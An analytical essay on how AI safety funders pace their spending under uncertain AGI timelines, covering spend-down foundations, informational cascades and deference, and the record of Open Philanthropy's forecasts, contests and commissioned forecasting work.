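A donor with a small staff can give effectively if it gives slowly, but on a short deadline it will probably have to make careless grants unless it hires more people. The Bechtel Foundation expanded from nine employees to 40 after it decided to close.

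The Diamond Foundation seems to have achieved all three, with a handful of staff, part-time advisers and an excellent record in AIDS research. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, the Lucille P. Markey Charitable Trust, which also supported medical research, gave away $500 million within a 15-year limit and kept its staff small. But the Diamond Foundation gave about $22 million a year on average and the Markey Trust about $33 million, and both could rely on existing universities and hospitals to employ the scientists. A donor who wants to spend $1 billion a year in a young field would have to give away far more money each year, without being able to rely on existing institutions in the same way.

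Reich advises donors to give the money to an organisation that makes grants for many donors, such as Coefficient Giving, so that each donor doesn't have to build a team. This is roughly what Moskovitz and Tuna do. But Coefficient Giving is itself short of grantmakers, so if many new donors follow Reich's advice at once, the same shortage will slow them all down.

### A chosen date and an unknown one

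All these funders chose their own deadlines, and several changed them.

| Funder | Original plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenwald Fund | Close by 1957 | Closed in 1948 |
| Diamond Foundation | Close at the end of 1996 | Closed on time |
| Atlantic Philanthropies | Finish grants in about 15 years from 2002 | Made its last grant in December 2016 |
| AVI CHAI Foundation | Close in 2026 | Moved the date to 2019 after losses in the 2008 crash |
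| Gates Foundation | Spend everything within 50 years of its trustees' deaths | Now plans to close in 2045 |

After the crash, AVI CHAI decided to close seven years earlier rather than cut its annual grants. A funder trying to spend its money before AGI arrives can also change its closing date, but it doesn't control or know when AGI will arrive, or whether that will happen within its planning period.

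Suppose a new funder follows Roberts's ten-year pattern and AGI's arrival has a constant hazard rate with a ten-year median. AGI then has a 19% chance of arriving during the first three years, while the funder is still learning, a 24% chance during the five years of full work, and a 7% chance during the last two. In the remaining 50% of cases, the funder closes first. Its research may still be useful when AGI arrives, but its grantees will need another donor.

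This makes it hard to know how much to spend on preparing for closure. Teaching a research group to raise money elsewhere is largely wasted if AGI arrives in year six and makes donations useless, but it may keep the group running if AGI arrives in year twenty. The models of AGI spending show what a fund loses by spending out too early, but they leave out this preparation, which takes years. Beldon, for example, began training its grantees in fundraising five years before it closed.

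A funder can also believe in a deadline without acting on it. Atlantic knew from 2002 roughly when its grants would end, and nobody outside could delay or cancel the date. For years, it still behaved at times like a permanent foundation. An AI safety funder that expects AGI in ten or fifteen years but spends slowly may be making the same mistake, so its slow spending doesn't prove that its forecast is insincere.

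The Diamond Foundation is the closest parallel to a funder trying to act before AGI arrives, because people were dying of AIDS while it decided what to do. Irene Diamond's urgency came from the epidemic as well as the foundation's closing date. But she and her husband had chosen the ten-year limit before they chose to fund work on AIDS, and the epidemic continued after the foundation closed in 1996. Even if she had misjudged how long the epidemic would last, money spent later would still have helped patients.

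She could also see how bad the problem was. New York's health department had counted more than 10,000 AIDS cases by June 1987, and deaths in the city that year were 20% higher than the year before. If the numbers had fallen, the foundation could have moved money to its other causes. AI safety funders can measure what current models do and count the accidents they cause, but can't tell from those figures how many years are left before AGI.

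## How a funder's forecast can come back to it as evidence

Nobody can measure how many years are left before AGI, so a funder has to rely partly on other people's judgement. Some of those people have read the funder's own forecast, and some depend on its grants. If they repeat its view, the funder may mistake the repetition for confirmation and become more confident without having learned anything. That added confidence could then make it spend faster, but only if each of these steps leads to the next.

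| Step | What has to be true | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The funder publishes a forecast | Readers can tell which dates it believes | Its staff disagree in public |
| Researchers and applicants adopt the forecast | They trust the funder, or think agreement wins grants | They have their own evidence, or see the funder support people who disagree |
| The funder hears its view from many people and becomes surer | Staff treat each person as separate evidence | Staff ask people how they arrived at their dates |
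| The budget rises | Beliefs about AGI affect the budget, and there are projects to fund | Share prices, hiring or the donors' other plans determine the budget |
| The funder pays more people to work on the premise | The new grantees discuss timelines and the funder listens | They do work that is useful at any date and rarely discuss dates |

Falling share prices affected Open Philanthropy's grants in 2022 more than Cotra's earlier AGI date did, which casts some doubt on the step from belief to budget. If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have only about a 17% chance of happening. But a funder can become overconfident long before the last step, and may then choose the wrong projects even if its budget never changes.

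A funder and the people it listens to can keep responding to each other's forecasts and still settle on a date. For example, if the funder moves its median AGI date a year earlier, the others might move theirs by half as much, and the funder might then move again by 40% of their change. If they keep responding in these proportions, the funder's second move is 0.2 years, its third is 0.04, and all its moves add up to 1.25 years. If the others copied 90% of each change and the funder copied 80% of theirs, the total would be about 3.6 years. The dates keep moving without limit only if each move is at least as large as the one before.

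### Counting one study five times

Suppose a funder puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A new study justifies doubling the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. Five grantees, all relying on that study, then tell the funder that AGI within ten years looks more likely than they had thought. If the funder treats their reports as five independent findings, it doubles the odds five times, to 32 to 4, or 89%.

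| Times the funder counts the study | Odds | Chance of AGI within ten years | Spending rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 2 to 4 | 33% | 4.1% |
| 2 | 4 to 4 | 50% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 8 to 4 | 67% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 32 to 4 | 89% | 22.0% |

The last column applies the simple spending formula with η = 1 and a constant hazard rate. For a $1 billion fund, the mistake raises the first year's grants from about $41 million to $220 million. If the funder wrote the study itself, four grantees are enough to cause the same error, because the funder has already counted the study once.

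Real grantees usually add some evidence of their own. If each of the five had private evidence that raised the odds by 10%, the correct answer would be 45%, while the funder who counted everything five times would reach 93%. Ignoring the grantees would also be a mistake, but a much smaller one.

The 2022 forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests that something like this was happening among people interested in AI safety. Many could quote a median date, but few seemed to have worked one out themselves. The post suggests that everyone was treating everyone else's date as independent when all the dates came from the same ten or so people. It recommends that people say whose forecast they are using and why, which would let listeners count that forecast only once.

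### Informational cascades

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how sensible people can end up copying one another. It introduces the idea with the example of a paper submitted to one academic journal after another. A referee can't judge the paper perfectly, so learning that another journal rejected it is a reason to reject it again. A third referee who hears of two rejections has even more reason. At some point referees will reject the paper whatever they think of it, and from then on another rejection provides no further evidence about its quality.

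This is an informational cascade, in which people do best by following those before them, regardless of their own information. In the basic model, people choose in turn between two options, and each has a private clue that points to the better one, say, 75% of the time. The first person follows their clue. The second does the same if the two clues agree and tosses a coin if they conflict. If the first two make the same choice, the third should copy them even if their own clue points the other way, and so should everyone afterwards. The group settles on the wrong option about 19% of the time, however large it is, whereas a thousand people who pooled their clues would almost never be wrong.

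When the best-informed person chooses first, everyone else immediately follows, and nobody else's clue is revealed. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that the third person and everyone after would be better off if the first were slightly less well informed than the rest, because the second would then act on their own clue and so reveal it. A funder that spends a year on a forecast and publishes it before anyone else has done comparable work is in much the same position as the best-informed person who chooses first.

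People in these models gain nothing by pleasing others. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 diners choosing between two restaurants, A and B, when general opinion slightly favours A. Ninety-nine have private tips that B is better, but the one whose tip favours A chooses first. The second diner's tip cancels out the first diner's, so she follows general opinion and chooses A, and the other 98 do the same. If she had followed her own tip, they would have gone to B. Banerjee contrasts this with an earlier explanation of herding, in which people are rewarded for convincing an employer that they are right. Grantees may face that incentive too, but they could all repeat a funder's forecast without it.

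Cascades are also easy to break. Public evidence weaker than a single person's clue can be enough to make people use their own information again. In the 75% example, the chance that the group is on the right option by the thousandth person rises from 81% to 86% with an average of one public clue, and to 98% with ten. New AI models provide public evidence every few months, so a mistaken cascade about timelines should not last very long if people pay attention to what the models can do.

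Another reason the basic model fits AI forecasting imperfectly is that people in the model see only what others chose, while Cotra published her reasoning and inputs. Readers could find her weak estimate of algorithmic progress and replace it, as some did. They can't do that with a bare statement such as "my median is 2040".

Forecasters also state probabilities instead of choosing between two options. If everyone's stated probability fully reflects what they know, perfectly rational people will eventually reach the truth. In *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, Eyster and Rabin (2010) assume that people make the ordinary mistake of treating each earlier person's opinion as if it reflected only that person's own information, when it also reflects the opinions before it. The third person counts the first person's evidence twice, the fourth counts it four times, and later people count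 it even more. In simulations of their main example, the group became completely certain of the wrong answer 11% of the time.

A rational herd can't be both very confident and often wrong. If it settles on the wrong restaurant 40% of the time, its average confidence can't exceed 60%. A rational observer who sees a hundred people walk into the same restaurant learns about only two people's clues, but a naive observer counts a hundred clues. Confidence that rises each time somebody repeats a forecast is therefore a warning sign for a funder, especially if nobody has presented new evidence.

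### Four ways to reach the same agreement

Suppose most of a funder's grantees say they share its belief that AGI will probably arrive within ten years. The funder may have selected people who already agreed with it, grantees may have tailored their statements to suit the funder, they may have deferred to its judgment, or they and the funder may have responded to the same AI progress. The funder should learn something different in each case.

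Selection means that the funder chose people who already agreed with it. Suppose a funder expects AGI within ten years, and 30% of 1,000 researchers agree. It supports 20% of those who agree and 5% of those who don't, perhaps because proposals that share its assumptions seem more sensible to it. It then has 60 grantees who agree and 35 who don't, so 63% share its view. If it assumes its grantees are representative of the field, it will overestimate agreement by about a factor of two, even though nobody has changed their mind or said anything untrue.

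Tailoring means applicants write what they think the funder wants to read. A researcher who privately expects AGI in 2050 might describe a project as urgent, or leave out the date. In a milder case, an applicant with a wide forecast can truthfully emphasise to one funder the chance that AGI comes early, and to another the chance that it comes late. The funder then learns more from the applications about its own reputation than about AGI.

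Few researchers have a year to spend on a forecast, so many reasonably defer to someone who does. The survey *Deference on AI timelines* asked 91 users of two forums in October 2022 whose views they relied on most. The top answers were their own judgement and Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other, followed by Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky. The survey's write-up groups Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors together as an "Open Philanthropy cluster" because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments.

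A funder that consulted those 91 people would have heard some of Open Philanthropy's reasoning repeated back to it. It is hard to say how much, because the respondents volunteered, the survey did not ask how much weight they gave each source, and the line between borrowing a view and checking it was vague. Some people may also have claimed an independent view because it sounds better. Still, the result shows that deference to people close to a funder was common in this group, and such deference can occur without anyone seeking a grant.

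In the remaining case, everyone changes their forecast because they have seen the same AI systems improve. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and found that their expected time to human-level AI had fallen by one to five decades since its 2022 survey, depending on the question. The participants had published at six leading AI venues, and it is unlikely that many of them answered to please AI safety funders. This is the best evidence that timelines can shorten across a field without a funding loop.

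Even so, a hundred people reacting to one new model share the same evidence about what it can do, so their reactions don't amount to a hundred separate discoveries. They do add their own judgements about what that evidence implies, which are useful if people formed them independently.

All four processes can happen at once. A funder might select a researcher who already had short timelines. That researcher might then adopt the funder's exact date and move it forward after the next model release.

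### Locking in a distant date

The same mistakes can make a funder too relaxed. Suppose the study in the earlier example had halved the odds of AGI within ten years instead of doubling them. Counting the study once, as the funder should, would lower the probability from 20% to 11%. A funder who counted it five times would end up below 1% and might think it had decades before it needed to hurry.

When Cotra's median forecast was 2050, a grant applicant who expected AGI by 2030 had a reason to sound more moderate, and researchers who deferred to her had a reason to plan for a long wait. The field's largest funder became known for a late forecast, which counts against the view that funding always pushes forecasts towards early dates.

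Short timelines strengthen the loop because they lead a funder to spend faster. In the simple formula with η = 1, a funder with a five-year median spends six times as large a share of its fund each year as one with a thirty-year median, so it can pay far more people to work on the premise that AGI is near. A funder with long timelines brings fewer new people into the discussion, but this may leave the field with too few people to notice if the funder's date is wrong.

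A forecast that puts AGI too early is exposed sooner than one that puts it too late. A forecast that AGI will almost certainly arrive by 2030 will look bad in 2031 if it hasn't, while one that puts it in the 2060s can survive for decades unless AI progress undermines it sooner. Early forecasts take longer to discredit when forecasters keep postponing the date by a year or two, because each new date takes time to test.

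### The charge that funding rewards urgency

Critics of short timelines have argued since at least 2019 that money favours people who say AGI is close. A project that promises results soon, or warns of an imminent danger, can justify a larger budget. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted a simulated human brain within ten years, and the European Union later backed the Human Brain Project, which had a budget of more than €1 billion. By 2019, no such simulation existed.

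A closer parallel is the Fifth Generation project, which Japan began in 1982 to build intelligent computers. Fear of falling behind helped American companies and the US Defense Department justify large programmes of their own. The Japanese project missed many of its goals, and some American computer scientists later said privately that colleagues had exaggerated the threat to win government money. The parallel with AI safety is still loose, because the scientists accused of exaggerating wanted money to build the technology.

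The critics also point out that sceptics can suffer for their views. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus recalled that after he attacked the AI methods of the 1960s, colleagues at MIT did not dare to be seen eating lunch with him. If doubters keep quiet or leave, a funder who asks the remaining researchers for their opinions will hear too much agreement, even if everyone answers honestly.

But researchers also had incentives to forecast later dates. AI funding had collapsed several times after earlier promises failed, so many researchers in the 2010s thought distant dates sounded more respectable, and some of the field's best-known scientists said publicly that AGI was far off. Examples of pressure in one direction don't establish the net effect. Measuring it would require something like an anonymous survey that asked researchers which forecasts they would be uncomfortable stating in public.

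Defenders also noted that many people with short timelines worked at nonprofits, which don't sell AI. This reply is weaker because research institutes and universities gain influence when a technology seems both promising and dangerous enough to need expert advice.

Another defence is that people can plan for early AGI without expecting it, for the reasons Cotton-Barratt gives. Planners should estimate the probabilities first and then consider how bad each outcome would be, so that they don't mistake their own urgency for a forecast of early AGI.

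Some AI safety researchers have said they can't fully explain their short timelines because the explanation would help others build AGI faster. The concern may be sincere, but listeners can't check the evidence, and neither can anyone to whom they repeat the conclusion. A forecaster in this position could still publish the probabilities and say roughly how much of the forecast depends on private arguments.

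A later version of the charge is about arguments instead of people. If funders pay many researchers to look for ways that AI could soon become dangerous, and few to look for reasons it might not, then even honest work will produce more and more arguments for one side. The reply is that universities already reward papers that expose the limits of AI systems. That helps, but a paper about what current models fail at isn't necessarily strong evidence about when AGI will arrive.

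AI has since advanced much faster than the sceptics of 2019 expected, so the forecasts they attacked look better now. That counts against the claim that short timelines were just a way to raise money. It doesn't rule out a loop in which a funder's forecast comes back to it as evidence, because a funder can be right about AGI and still be far more confident than its evidence justifies.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

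A funder could learn a lot by comparing forecasts across people and over time. The table shows what each process would produce if it acted alone.

| Comparison | Selection | Tailoring | Deference | Same AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A grantee's forecasts before and after the first grant | No change | Only the applications change | Both private and public views move towards the funder's | Both change when AI advances |
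| Anonymous forecasts and signed ones | The same | Anonymous ones are further from the funder's | The same | The same |
| Rejected applicants and grantees | Rejected applicants disagree with the funder more | Both agree on paper | Both have borrowed the funder's view | Both have moved |
| People who never seek AI safety money | No change | No change | Only the funder's readers move | They move at the same time |
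| The funder changes its forecast without any AI news | It gradually chooses different people | The next applications change | Private forecasts change soon afterwards | No change |

Shared mistakes are especially useful evidence of deference. Many people could independently notice that AI is improving quickly, but few would assume, as Cotra did, that algorithms become about 30% more efficient each year. If dozens of forecasts used that figure, most of them probably took it from her report.

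Two funders with different public timelines could compare applications from the same researcher. If the researcher gave one funder an early AGI date and the other a late one in the same month, neither selection nor AI progress would explain the difference. A difference in emphasis would be weaker evidence that the researcher had tailored the forecast to the funder, because applicants can reasonably choose the project that suits each funder.

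Before releasing a new forecast, a funder could also show it to a random half of the researchers it consults, then ask all of them to give their own AGI dates anonymously. A difference between the halves would measure deference, since anonymity removes most of the reason to flatter the funder. Asking half of each group to sign their answers would also measure how much researchers tailor them to please the funder. Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly suggest that a patient who wants a second opinion may do well not to tell the second doctor what the first one said.

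## What the record shows about funders' forecasts and grantees' urgency

No AI safety funder appears to have run an experiment like that, so the evidence comes from people's memories, a few documents written at the time, and the contests and surveys that funders paid for. Most of it concerns Open Philanthropy between 2016 and 2023.

### The charge against Open Philanthropy

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky claimed that Open Philanthropy's long timelines had controlled its grants. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which sought funding from Open Philanthropy. He recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that two reports represented the organisation's view: Cotra's forecast and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He says they told him that decisions about MIRI's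 funding would start from roughly those views, so MIRI should address them if it wanted a grant.

An applicant who hears this can dispute the funder's premises or write as though they were true, and disputing them is riskier.

Yudkowsky asked anyone who wanted to prove him wrong for cases from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 in which people with shorter timelines, or higher estimates of the risk, had controlled substantial grants. He would also have accepted cases in which Open Philanthropy put its reputation behind such views. Evidence of internal disagreement wouldn't count, and neither would public statements that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared the organisation to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance of sinking within a week while somebody else is trying to get people into the lifeboats.

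Rohin Shah partly agreed. He wrote that if someone had to attribute one view to Open Philanthropy in 2020, it would be a median timeline of about thirty years and a risk of about 10%. But he remembered the organisation taking care not to impose that view. When he worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, he asked an Open Philanthropy employee for an opinion. The employee refused because they wanted to avoid grantees "overfitting to their beliefs". Shah found this frustrating and argued that he and his colleagues were too opinionated to copy anyone.

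Shah conceded that researchers may have conformed anyway. He thought they deferred to Open Philanthropy more for its reputation than for its money, and that Yudkowsky's readers deferred to Yudkowsky just as much without noticing it.

Yudkowsky and Shah can both be remembering accurately, since they describe different employees talking to different grantees. One employee's caution does little good if a colleague tells another applicant which reports to read.

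Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, believes that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding went to work aimed at AGI arriving in less than thirty years, with a risk above 10%. Many staff thought they could make the most difference in those cases, and many also thought those cases likely. He thinks the programme would have looked very different if staff had done what was best for AGI more than thirty years away and a risk below 10%. He acknowledged that he had given evidence for only some of this.

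Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He thought that a funder that tells researchers the danger is probably distant, but asks for some papers just in case, tends to get papers that do more harm than good. He and Shlegeris were partly answering different questions. Shlegeris described what the grants were for, while Yudkowsky was also concerned with how the funder's public view affected everyone else's sense of urgency. A funder can pay for work on scenarios where AGI arrives early and still make later dates seem like the respectable opinion.

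### Short timelines kept private

Another participant described a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or treated as senior advisers on AI. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked their audience to keep this confidential. They feared others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in without also concluding that it was dangerous. The participant didn't name the speakers.

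In the EA Forum version of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, William MacAskill similarly recalls that in 2017 many people, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, expected AGI within ten to twenty years. His impression is that people around the organisation generally had shorter timelines than Cotra's report later gave.

If these accounts are right, the published forecast put AGI later than many of the funder's advisers did. Anyone who deferred to it would have planned for more time than those advisers expected to have. The usual accusation is nearly the opposite, that AI safety money encourages people to exaggerate how near AGI is.

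Davidson's 2023 report gave a shorter timeline and appeared about two months after ChatGPT, and a cynic might also suspect Open Philanthropy of holding it back. Someone who helped to build the model says a working spreadsheet existed by December 2021 and the report was essentially finished before ChatGPT came out. Shah added that a large, dysfunctional organisation could hardly have noticed the change in public mood, revised its strategy and published a polished report in two months.

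The timing makes deliberate suppression unlikely, but the long review meant that most outsiders couldn't read Open Philanthropy's model with shorter timelines for more than a year. In August 2022, Cotra publicly moved her forecast to 2040, which was closer to the model's.

### How far to trust the recollections

These people were describing events from three to nine years earlier, after AI had advanced much faster than most of them expected, and they could easily remember having been more worried than they were. Several also had a stake in the answer. Yudkowsky's institute had wanted Open Philanthropy's money, Shah had worked at a centre it funded, and Shlegeris runs one of Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grantees. When Karnofsky defended the programme in the same thread, he was defending his own decisions.

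Records from the time are more reliable. Toby Ord still had the results of an exercise he ran in 2017 with eight staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, including himself. Each drew a curve showing the probability of AGI by each date, without seeing the others'. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value, 2034, contradicts Yudkowsky's claim that effective altruists at Oxford shared Open Philanthropy's long timelines. But the exercise took place three years before Cotra's report, so it can't show whether the same people later moved towards her date.

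In a 2016 passage quoted in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Karnofsky named Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt as the technical advisers he had talked to most about AI progress. He called them close friends whom he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and warned that they were not a representative sample of researchers. Amodei and Olah later helped to found Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's early belief that AGI might come soon therefore owed something to a small circle of like-minded people, because Karnofsky, as people ordinarily do, had asked the experts he knew.

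One participant cited Open Philanthropy's write-up of a grant to MIRI. Staff had reportedly considered anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million and chosen the lowest amount because of the signal a larger grant would send. The example doesn't show whether timelines affected the decision, though, and Open Philanthropy may have been cautious because of MIRI's poor reputation among academics.

Nobody in the thread counted the grants made before 2022 by the AGI dates they were based on. Such a count would test Shlegeris's claim better than people's memories do, although many projects would be hard to classify because they are useful under several possible AGI dates.

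The whole dispute also assumes that the 2050 forecast was too late. Cotra was forecasting AI that could speed up economic growth about tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year. In December 2025, Matthew Barnett, another participant, gave 2045 as his median for that event. Someone who quotes 2030 for AGI and someone who quotes 2045 for explosive economic growth may disagree much less than it seems. A funder that compares their dates without checking definitions could mistake a difference in definitions for a change of opinion.

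### A prize for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund tried to reverse the incentive to agree with a funder by offering up to $1.5 million for analysis that changed its beliefs about AI. The fund wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) that the answers could affect how it spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, gave a 20% chance that AGI would arrive by the start of 2043.

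The table shows what an entrant had to achieve and the spending rate each probability would imply under the simple formula, with η = 1 and a constant hazard rate.

| Chance of AGI by 2043 | Prize for moving the fund there | Spending rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | $1.5 million | Below 0.15% |
| 10% | $500,000 | 0.5% |
| 20% (starting point) | | 1.1% |
| 45% | $500,000 | 2.9% |
| Above 75% | $1.5 million | Above 6.8% |

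The fund was therefore paying for arguments that could have sped up or slowed its giving by a factor of two or more. The thresholds slightly favoured people who expected AGI late, who could win $500,000 by cutting the odds by a factor of 2.25. People who expected it early had to raise the odds by a factor of 3.3 to win the same amount.

Beckstead and colleagues recognised that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI safety would admit a mistake. They arranged for the company Good Judgment to choose an independent panel of superforecasters, who could recommend a prize of $200,000 or more for an entrant the fund had wrongly passed over. But the fund also planned to rely partly on researchers it trusted when deciding which entries to take seriously.

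The announcement also shows how closely the thinking of that year's two biggest funders was connected. Beckstead explained the 20% by citing Davidson's report, Cotra's report and other work from Open Philanthropy, because he admired the research and was familiar with it. Applicants who heard similar timelines from both funders were therefore not hearing two independent opinions.

FTX collapsed before the deadline, and Beckstead told entrants that they were very unlikely to be paid. The prize offer produced arguments both for and against urgency. LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists essays including "Why I think strong general AI is coming soon" and "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely". A researcher writing as porby, who already had a part-time grant for AI safety work, wrote the first, and later said that it would almost certainly not exist without the prize or some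 other payment.

### The 2023 contest and its winners

Open Philanthropy took up the idea. In *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2022) promised a smaller competition so that entrants' work wouldn't be wasted. One commenter asked for judges from outside effective altruism, to test the fear that the movement had become an echo chamber.

The judges were all Open Philanthropy employees. According to the contest rules (Open Philanthropy, 2023), the organisation kept their names secret so that entrants couldn't aim their essays at any one person's beliefs. But it also disclosed in the rules that the judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%, and that its published research broadly represented their views, so entrants could still tailor their essays to the panel's general views.

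*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reported that 135 essays competed for $225,000. All six winners were more sceptical about AI risk than the judges. One argued that deceptive AI was less than 1% likely to arise by default, and another that AI trained to imitate people was probably safe. *AGI and the EMH*, which argued that financial markets weren't expecting transformative AI, shared first prize. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a tournament whose results it called the best recent challenge to its views on AI. Superforecasters in the tournament had expected slower progress and less danger than Open Philanthropy did.

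The $300,000 went to people who argued for less urgency, which is some evidence against the theory that safety funders reward urgency. The strength of that evidence depends on how many of the good essays were sceptical. If they had been split evenly between the two sides, the chance of six sceptical winners would have been 1 in 64. If four fifths had been sceptical, it would have been about 1 in 4. The announcement doesn't include a breakdown of the 135 entries by side.

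Some of the essays entered in the contest argued for earlier dates. Hobbhahn's criticism of the biological anchors was one of them, and it won nothing, though it turned out to be right about the direction of Cotra's error. Ted Sanders, who had entered the essay on AGI by 2043, noticed that only one of the six winners was mainly about timelines. The contest therefore gave funders less help in deciding how fast to spend than its title suggested.

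Yudkowsky thought the outcome was predictable. In his view, Open Philanthropy wanted to look daring without holding extreme opinions, so it welcomed critics who made its views look bold but not those who thought it too relaxed. Another participant replied that one could as easily argue the opposite, that a funder would reward more extreme views to make its own look moderate. Because this kind of explanation could fit either set of winners, the actual result is weak evidence for it. The contest probably wouldn't have existed if FTX had survived.

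Schukraft's simpler explanation was that the judges were looking for the best challenges to their own views, and those happened to be sceptical. He added that the essays had not changed the judges' views very much. Open Philanthropy was willing to pay people who disagreed with it, but the contest is poor evidence that disagreement changed its grants.

Zach Stein-Perlman, a forum user, feared that people would defer to the judges' choices because of Open Philanthropy's status, despite its warning that the judges didn't endorse every argument. A contest can itself start a cascade if readers remember that an essay won a prize but never see a rebuttal. Zvi Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal of the essay on markets, but he hadn't thought to enter it.

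### Outside forecasters who expected less

Open Philanthropy also paid for outside forecasts. In 2019 it commissioned predictions of AI progress from Metaculus, and Prieto (2023) later scored them publicly in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. The same questions ran on the forecasting platform Hypermind, under a contract that Open Philanthropy valued at $121,124.

Two years later it paid Hypermind for another set, which Steinhardt designed. For one question, forecasters predicted how well AI would do in June 2022 on a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. The best score in 2021 was 44%. The forecasters expected 57%, but the result was 68%, which they had thought extremely unlikely. Steinhardt admits in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that he and the experts he talked to had underestimated progress too.

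The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were also too cautious. They expected the most expensive AI training run to cost $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050, both far below Cotra's forecast for 2025. They gave AI a low chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it won one that year. Yudkowsky claimed they had put the chance at 1%, but a participant who checked the tournament report found that it must have been at least 5%.

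If forecasters had been telling Open Philanthropy what it already believed, their predictions should have been more aggressive than they were. The tournament is weaker evidence of this than Steinhardt's forecasts, because Open Philanthropy didn't pay for it. But in December 2022, two months after the tournament ended, Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute, whose results had just contradicted Open Philanthropy's beliefs.

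Yudkowsky suggested that the forecasters might have guessed that their client secretly wanted them to disagree in the cautious direction. Steinhardt's more ordinary explanation is that nearly everyone was surprised by how fast AI improved at mathematics, and the better forecasters adjusted quickly after their first mistake. Forecasters on these platforms also build their reputations on accuracy, so they have less reason to please a client than a research group that needs its grant renewed. Their independence is reassuring about commissioned forecasts, but it is little evidence of what grantees write in applications.

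Forecasts have since come closer to the results. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the main exception was a test of cybersecurity skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had judged the test by how hard it looked and ignored the existing trend.

### One model, two dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, used a funder's method but rejected its date. He called Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines and thought everyone's forecast should be a variation on it. Then he changed each input in her spreadsheet to what he thought more accurate and got a median of about 2030.

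Yudkowsky asked what use a model was if it could give either 2030 or 2050. He said people might as well admit that they started with an intuition and looked for inputs to match. Kokotajlo agreed that people often do this, and that his own intuitions still play a central role. But he remembered his intuitions shifting as he worked with the model, rather than adjusting the model to fit them.

His memory is hard to verify, but the twenty-year difference is good evidence that he didn't simply copy Open Philanthropy's forecast. He took from Open Philanthropy a way of organising the question. That is better than copying, because he had to defend each change he made. But the 2030 and 2050 forecasts are still both unreliable if the amount of computation is a poor guide to when AGI arrives.

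### Who pays the forecasters now

By 2026 Coefficient Giving's public position had moved towards early dates for AGI, and its spending had sped up. Oehlsen's first reason for speeding up was that experts' timelines had shortened, but she didn't name the experts. The same September post by Coefficient Giving announced $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which it called "a public source of truth on the trajectory of AI". That is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI in the previous four years, so the yearly amount has risen at least 2.7-fold.

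Epoch AI's data influence many of the experts, whose shorter timelines encourage Coefficient Giving to spend more, including on Epoch AI. It is unknown whether money has biased any of the judgements in this loop, and nothing in the record shows that it has.

| Forecaster or study | Main money disclosed |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years from Coefficient Giving |
| Forecasting Research Institute | $6.3 million over three years from Open Philanthropy |
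| Its expert panel on AI | $1.07 million over two years from Open Philanthropy, and support from Craig Falls |
| METR | The Audacious Project, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and foundations |
| AI Futures Project | $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors |

The sum for the expert panel comes from Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and Karger and Kuusela (2026) acknowledge the same funder. Karger and Kuusela asked experts and the public about AI's effects on the economy. They found that experts disagreed mainly about what those effects would be if AI became very capable, and less about how fast AI would progress.

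A funder that consults Epoch AI and the expert panel is therefore using two sources it pays for. The panel's design offers some protection against bias. Its research team includes Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for doubting claims of imminent AGI. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel asks open questions, such as what AI's cognitive limitations are, and turns common answers into forecasts that it can score later. It also surveys superforecasters and members of the public, most of whom will never apply for an AI safety grant.

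*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a panel's new answers to a question about AGI first asked in the summer of 2025. Because the same people answered both times, a change in the forecasts can't come from choosing different experts. If the public and the superforecasters change their forecasts when the experts do, the shift is more likely a response to AI progress than to grants.

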